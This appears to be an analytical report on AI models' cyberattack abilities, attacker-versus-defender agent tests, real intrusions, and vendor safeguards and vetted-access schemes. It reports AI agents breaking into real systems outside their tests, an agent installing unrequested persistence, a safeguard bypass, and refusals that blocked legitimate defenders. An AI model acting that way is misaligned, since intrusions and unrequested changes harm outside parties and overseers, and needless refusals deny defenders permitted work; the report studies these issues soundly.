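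Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run. Some reports contrasted that figure with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a network and breaking into one are different tasks. AISI did not publish a time for human attackers.

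Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A fixed list of known techniques would not have been enough, so the result is good evidence that current models can work out a new attack on a fairly secure network.

It is weaker evidence about a defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main limits:

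- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

The agents also had a better starting position than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This effectively gave them a foothold inside the network, a starting point AISI plans to test separately from a start outside it.

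Not every difference made the test easier. Thesis9 notes that a small network with no cloud systems or users gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a skilled person directing the agent could improve it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model can do well on an easy system and still fail on a harder one. In July, it nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the Zero Energy result.

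Tests on real products show a similar jump from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which agents look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

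A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for this kind of skill if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy result to support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. Neither criterion requires the model to evade a security team, so a Critical rating does not show how a model would do against one.

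### What an active defender changes

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 against a defending AI agent on two simulated networks, one modelled on a business and the other on a military organisation. The defender had 30 minutes before the attack to change passwords, tighten firewalls and review settings. It then watched for signs of intrusion and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services.

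The attacker broke into the business network in all ten runs and took over 2 to 12 machines each time. In all ten runs on the military network, the defender either held the attacker off or reached a stalemate. This pattern was the same whichever model the defender used and whichever hacking group the attacker was told to imitate.

So the design of the network mattered more than which model defended it. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the business network and about 48 for the military one. The contested runs lasted only about six hours, but Balassone and colleagues argue that time alone doesn't explain why the attacker failed on the military network, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end.

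A defender's tools can even help an attacker. In eight of the ten business runs, the attacker took control of the defender's software for managing its machines and used it to direct the attack.

In previous work by some of the same researchers, adding an AI defender reduced attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%. That range is too wide to predict results on a defended network from a score on an undefended one. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI systems for cybersecurity, and one of its models served as a defender. The researchers did not test a human security team, which might recognise an unusual attack sooner than an AI defender or take longer to respond.

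### Zealot, a cloud demonstration

Zero Energy had no cloud systems, so it could not test the identities and permissions that cloud audits examine. Unit 42 tested these with Zealot, a set of cloud-attacking agents that it described in April 2026. A supervising agent chose what to do next and passed tasks to three others, which specialised in networks, web applications and cloud permissions. Only the supervisor saw everything the group had learned.

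The researchers put Zealot on a virtual machine inside an isolated Google Cloud environment and told it to take sensitive data from a particular database service. They had built weaknesses into the environment but did not tell Zealot's agents which ones to use. Zealot combined several of these weaknesses, obtained credentials, gave itself more permissions and copied the data out.

Researchers sometimes had to step in when Zealot's agents got caught in loops, and one agent would fixate on a network address that a person could immediately see was irrelevant. Zealot also took steps nobody had requested, such as setting up a way to return to a machine it had entered. An auditor would have to find and remove such changes after a test.

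Unit 42's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that AI-driven cloud attacks have reached "functional maturity". Unit 42 doesn't report how many runs succeeded, how long they took or which models it used. No defender tried to stop the agents, and the researchers had made sure that an attack route existed. Unit 42 says most clouds contain similar weaknesses but gives no figures, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that address them.

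The demonstration shows that agents could turn familiar misconfigurations into a complete theft. AISI's audit of its own platform is stronger evidence that agents can find an attack route, because nobody had planted the five-step chain there. Neither exercise shows what would have happened if a security team had responded.

### Attacks on real organisations

Models have also broken into real systems that nobody had invited them to test. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are direct evidence that skill in a test can carry over to real targets. They are weaker evidence about well-defended targets, since an exposed password lets an intruder avoid many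 of the defences.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign in which people had deliberately used Claude Code against real targets. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* reports that the AI did up to 90% of the work and people intervened only occasionally.

Anthropic runs the service, so it was well placed to know that the attackers had used its model. The 90% figure is harder to interpret, because someone who chooses the targets and approves a few important decisions may do only a tenth of the work, yet the campaign could still depend on them. The figure also doesn't show whether the AI succeeded more often than a human team would have.

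The role of AI is less certain in a series of attacks on companies that provide tools and computing for AI developers. At least nine of these companies disclosed incidents in October 2026, and Wiz later added three more to its list. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) summarizes what each company had reported by the end of the month.

Three of the companies, Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working together. Most of the investigations were unfinished, and little technical detail was public. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning traced their incidents to an intruder's access to credentials. Railway suspected privilege escalation in the systems that build its software, Warp pointed to an outside supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system.

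Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, directly observed how some of the stolen credentials were used. Someone tested two companies' keys to AI services within 30 minutes of the theft. Days later, the thieves used one key to send about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, mostly to Anthropic's Opus models. This shows that they worked quickly and automated much of what they did, but not that agents planned the break-ins, because an ordinary script can test keys and send requests just as fast.

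Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or supplier that linked the attacks, but they thought the attacks fitted a wider pattern of recently reported attacks by agents and a growing market for stolen AI access. This is plausible, since the intruders looked for the same kind of credentials at each company, but it doesn't show whether one group was responsible or how many of the break-ins depended on AI. OpenCode and CommandCode believe the attackers wanted to train another model on the outputs of the models they reached, though a simpler motive would be to sell the access to people who want cheap AI.

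In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had traced incidents to agent software originally built for red teams. The most prominent of these tools was Artex, which was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission.

The clearest sign that auditing tools carry over to attack is that criminals are using them. The NCSC adds that the agents gave attackers no abilities they could not already have obtained. Good basic security may therefore still stop these attackers, but their attacks are faster, so organisations that have left old flaws open have less time to fix them.

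### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can search their own systems first, with the source code, the settings and as many accounts as they need. AISI's engineers fixed the weaknesses in their platform before any known intruder used them. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws than before. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

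A company gains no advantage from being allowed to audit its cloud if it never does so, and a patch protects only those who install it. For this reason, Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents. He thinks AI lets intruders find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, though it has not created new ways to attack.

Those who think attackers will gain more usually start with the difficulty of repair. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* says flaws are much easier to find and exploit than to patch. Open-source maintainers have made slow progress on the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, which supports this claim for third-party software. Even Cloudflare needs five days to get its most urgent repairs into production, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less than one day.

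That comparison involves different systems, but it suggests that a defender who starts searching on the same day as an attacker will often finish too late. The problem is worse when a flaw becomes public before most users can install the fix. It is less serious for misconfigurations, which the owner can often correct without waiting for anyone else.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated attacks will probably grow faster than automated defences. An attacker's agent that makes a mistake may only lose access to one victim, but a defender's agent that wrongly locks an account or blocks a connection can stop a hospital or a shop from working. People therefore have good reason to approve the defending agent's actions first, which slows the response to an attack that may take only hours.

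Low costs also make failure easier for attackers to accept. The real success rate against defended companies is unknown, but suppose an agent succeeds against only 2% of them and each attempt costs $168, as the median Zero Energy solution did. A criminal who does not care which company is the victim would spend an average of $8,400 per success. A human team would charge far more for 50 attempts. A spy who needs one particular company's secrets cannot spread attempts across many companies, and would lose more by being noticed.

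The record of real attacks does not yet settle the argument. In early November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if some criminals have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. Investigators would need to compare all attacks over time, including those that did not use AI, to tell whether AI has increased total harm.

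Attacks depend on willingness as well as skill. Mandia, a security expert quoted by Axios, thinks fear of retaliation by the US government will probably keep hackers from seriously damaging critical infrastructure. That fear may restrain a foreign state more than a criminal group that steals AI credentials.

Defenders also have a head start if they get the best models first. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An organisation that audits its cloud with a new frontier model may have several months to fix what it finds before anyone can download a model of similar skill. The gap has narrowed from six to ten months for most of 2025.

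Attackers can sometimes use stolen keys instead of waiting for open-weight models. The keys stolen in October worked with Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but requests to the more capable Fable 5.1 failed.

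## Model safeguards and who gets access

AI companies want to let auditors use their models' hacking skills while keeping intruders from doing so, but both may ask for the same thing. Suppose a retailer hires a consultant to find out whether an ordinary staff account can reach payroll data. A thief who had stolen that account would give a model the same account and the same task.

The consultant has the retailer's permission, but it is in a contract outside the conversation. The consultant could show the model the contract, but the thief could forge one, and the model can't contact the retailer to check. A safeguard based only on the request has to treat both people alike, so it either helps the thief or blocks the consultant.

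Even when harmful and legitimate requests differ, a fairly accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It will block 95 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. A company may still accept that, because one successful attack can do far more harm than an interrupted audit.

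### Blocking and rerouting

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Fable relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

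When Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5, the company told the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Rerouting lets some work continue at lower quality, though the weaker model may refuse too.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a stricter classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

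Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's tests, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. The bypass had therefore given users little they could not get elsewhere, so blocking it added little protection.

### Anthropic's vetted access

Vetted access programmes give providers information that a request can't, such as who the user is and what their organisation does. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, its early-access scheme for Mythos Preview. In October 2026, it opened a three-tier programme for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and moved Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms in force in early December.

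| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

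A cloud audit could need different levels of access at different stages. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, so reading files may need no approval. Checking whether a reported weakness is real falls under Defense Access, and sending an agent to break into a live system probably requires Red Team Access.

In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This addresses the problem of missing permission, but only through a general promise. Anthropic does not describe checking permission for each test, so an approved employee could still misuse the model.

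Consultants need further approval to use the model for clients. They can apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff use the model and the client receives only a reviewed report or other finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

Some organisations may not qualify at all. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons, including doubts about an applicant's identity, a risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, so a foreign electricity company's application may depend partly on that government's view of the company.

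Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block permitted work even after approval. It also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that overload a service.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defensive work such as code review and incident response. Red is for advanced security testing and is open only to organisations. OpenAI gives the following rules for its main models as of late November.

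| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

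OpenAI therefore does not relax the safeguards on its newest models for an independent researcher with Blue. Even an approved organisation has to switch Daybreak on, because it is off by default. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

OpenAI has two kinds of safeguard, and the tiers affect them differently. A system outside the model screens requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Blue removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused many requests that could serve either defence or attack.

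OpenAI wrote its own test of how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as privilege escalation and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test covers only advanced work, so the scores don't show how often the model refuses Blue users' requests for routine defence.

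GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

### Monitoring approved users

Both companies also monitor approved users. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, though some organisations are exempt. Its staff can review activity that an automated system has flagged. OpenAI combines monitoring with identity checks and legal declarations.

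Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. For example, an account that has reviewed one company's code for months might suddenly start probing dozens of unrelated companies. But by the time anyone notices, the model may already have helped with part of an attack.

Vetting an organisation is of little use if a thief can steal its access. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December. Replacing keys weekly limits how long a thief can use one, but in October's attacks on AI developer platforms, someone tested stolen keys within half an hour.

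### What refusals cost defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. The SemiAnalysis auditors, who tested rented GPU clusters with normal safeguards on, give one of the more detailed accounts of these refusals.

Nanos and colleagues found that refusals were the biggest obstacle to building their proofs of concept. Fable rejected even simple questions about CVEs and passed the requests to Opus 4.8, which also refused. GPT-5.6 Sol was more flexible at first but later began refusing too.

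Switching to open-weight models solved only part of the problem. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also refused many requests for working proofs of concept, even for authorised tests. DeepSeek V4 refused less often but was less reliable. The auditors don't estimate how much time they lost to the refusals or say whether they missed any flaws as a result.

In July, Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models and had less time to work around refusals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion to frontier models run by outside companies for analysis. Those companies' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands.

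The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which models had attacked it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one not yet released. Safeguards on commercial models had hindered Hugging Face during the attack.

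Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it benefits from a story in which one solves the problem. But it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards. It advises choosing and testing a model that can run in-house before an incident happens. Vetted access also has to be arranged beforehand. Anthropic's Defense Access covers this kind of log analysis, but even a two-day review would be too slow during an attack.

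Approval can be fairly quick when there is no emergency. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude Code and getting approval a few days after applying.

### How long restrictions can delay misuse

A company can restrict its own model, but it can't stop someone else from releasing an equally capable one. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. How long restrictions delay access to a capability therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

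AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. On the simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

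The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their capabilities.

By late October, AISI had listed no newer estimate of the gap in months. In July, however, it tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they found it significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block attack work. SemiAnalysis, however, encountered frequent refusals, perhaps because the two groups asked for different things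 or ran the model differently.

Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. If AISI's July estimate still holds, a model with similar cyber skills will become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump is hard to copy, restrictions could work for longer.

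They could also fail much sooner. A criminal may steal an approved organisation's access or find a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such bypasses.

Approved defenders can keep a lead of several months even after an open-weight model catches up with one closed model, as long as companies keep releasing better closed models and the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same. But a month spent waiting for approval uses up a quarter of a four-month lead.

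### The case for and against restriction

OpenAI expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and wants to give trusted defenders its strongest tools first. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, which makes it especially attractive to criminals. Both companies accept that a determined attacker may still get past their safeguards. Anthropic argues that its safeguards make that costly and difficult, and that several layers protect better than one.

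Another reason OpenAI gives for controls is that a model with fewer safeguards may itself behave badly. In tests by AISI and Anthropic, agents attacked real outsiders, so this is a serious concern even when the user is honest, and vetting users does not prevent it.

Nanos and colleagues reply that restrictions push honest researchers towards weaker models. They compare this to "fighting with one hand tied behind your back" and say that nobody can keep up with security research without being able to discuss it openly with a frontier model. Attackers don't need to follow any company's rules. The argument is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well, because blocking it on a closed model slows defenders but barely hinders attackers.

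David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, similarly sees "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. This is one user's account, and it concerns fixing bugs, which is easier to justify than writing working exploits.

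AI companies and their critics mostly agree that legitimate defenders should have access to strong models. They disagree about how many requests from everyone else to block, and how hard it should be to get approval. The companies hold much of the evidence that could help settle this. They could publish how often their safeguards block approved defenders, and how many blocked requests they later link to attacks.

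Data on what attackers do after a refusal would also help in judging the restrictions. If most switch to an open-weight model and succeed anyway, the restrictions mainly burden defenders. If they give up or resort to stealing access to closed models, the restrictions are more useful. October's key thefts suggest that criminals still want access to closed models, but not that they need it for attacks.

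Researchers could more easily measure how much safeguards hinder auditors. They could run the same authorised cloud audit with a closed model under standard safeguards, the same model under vetted access, and the best open-weight model, then compare the real weaknesses found and the hours of human work needed. If the closed model did much worse under standard safeguards than under vetted access, that would strengthen the case for approving more auditors and doing so faster. If the open-weight model found nearly as much as the vetted one, it would be hard to argue that restricting the closed model keeps much from attackers.
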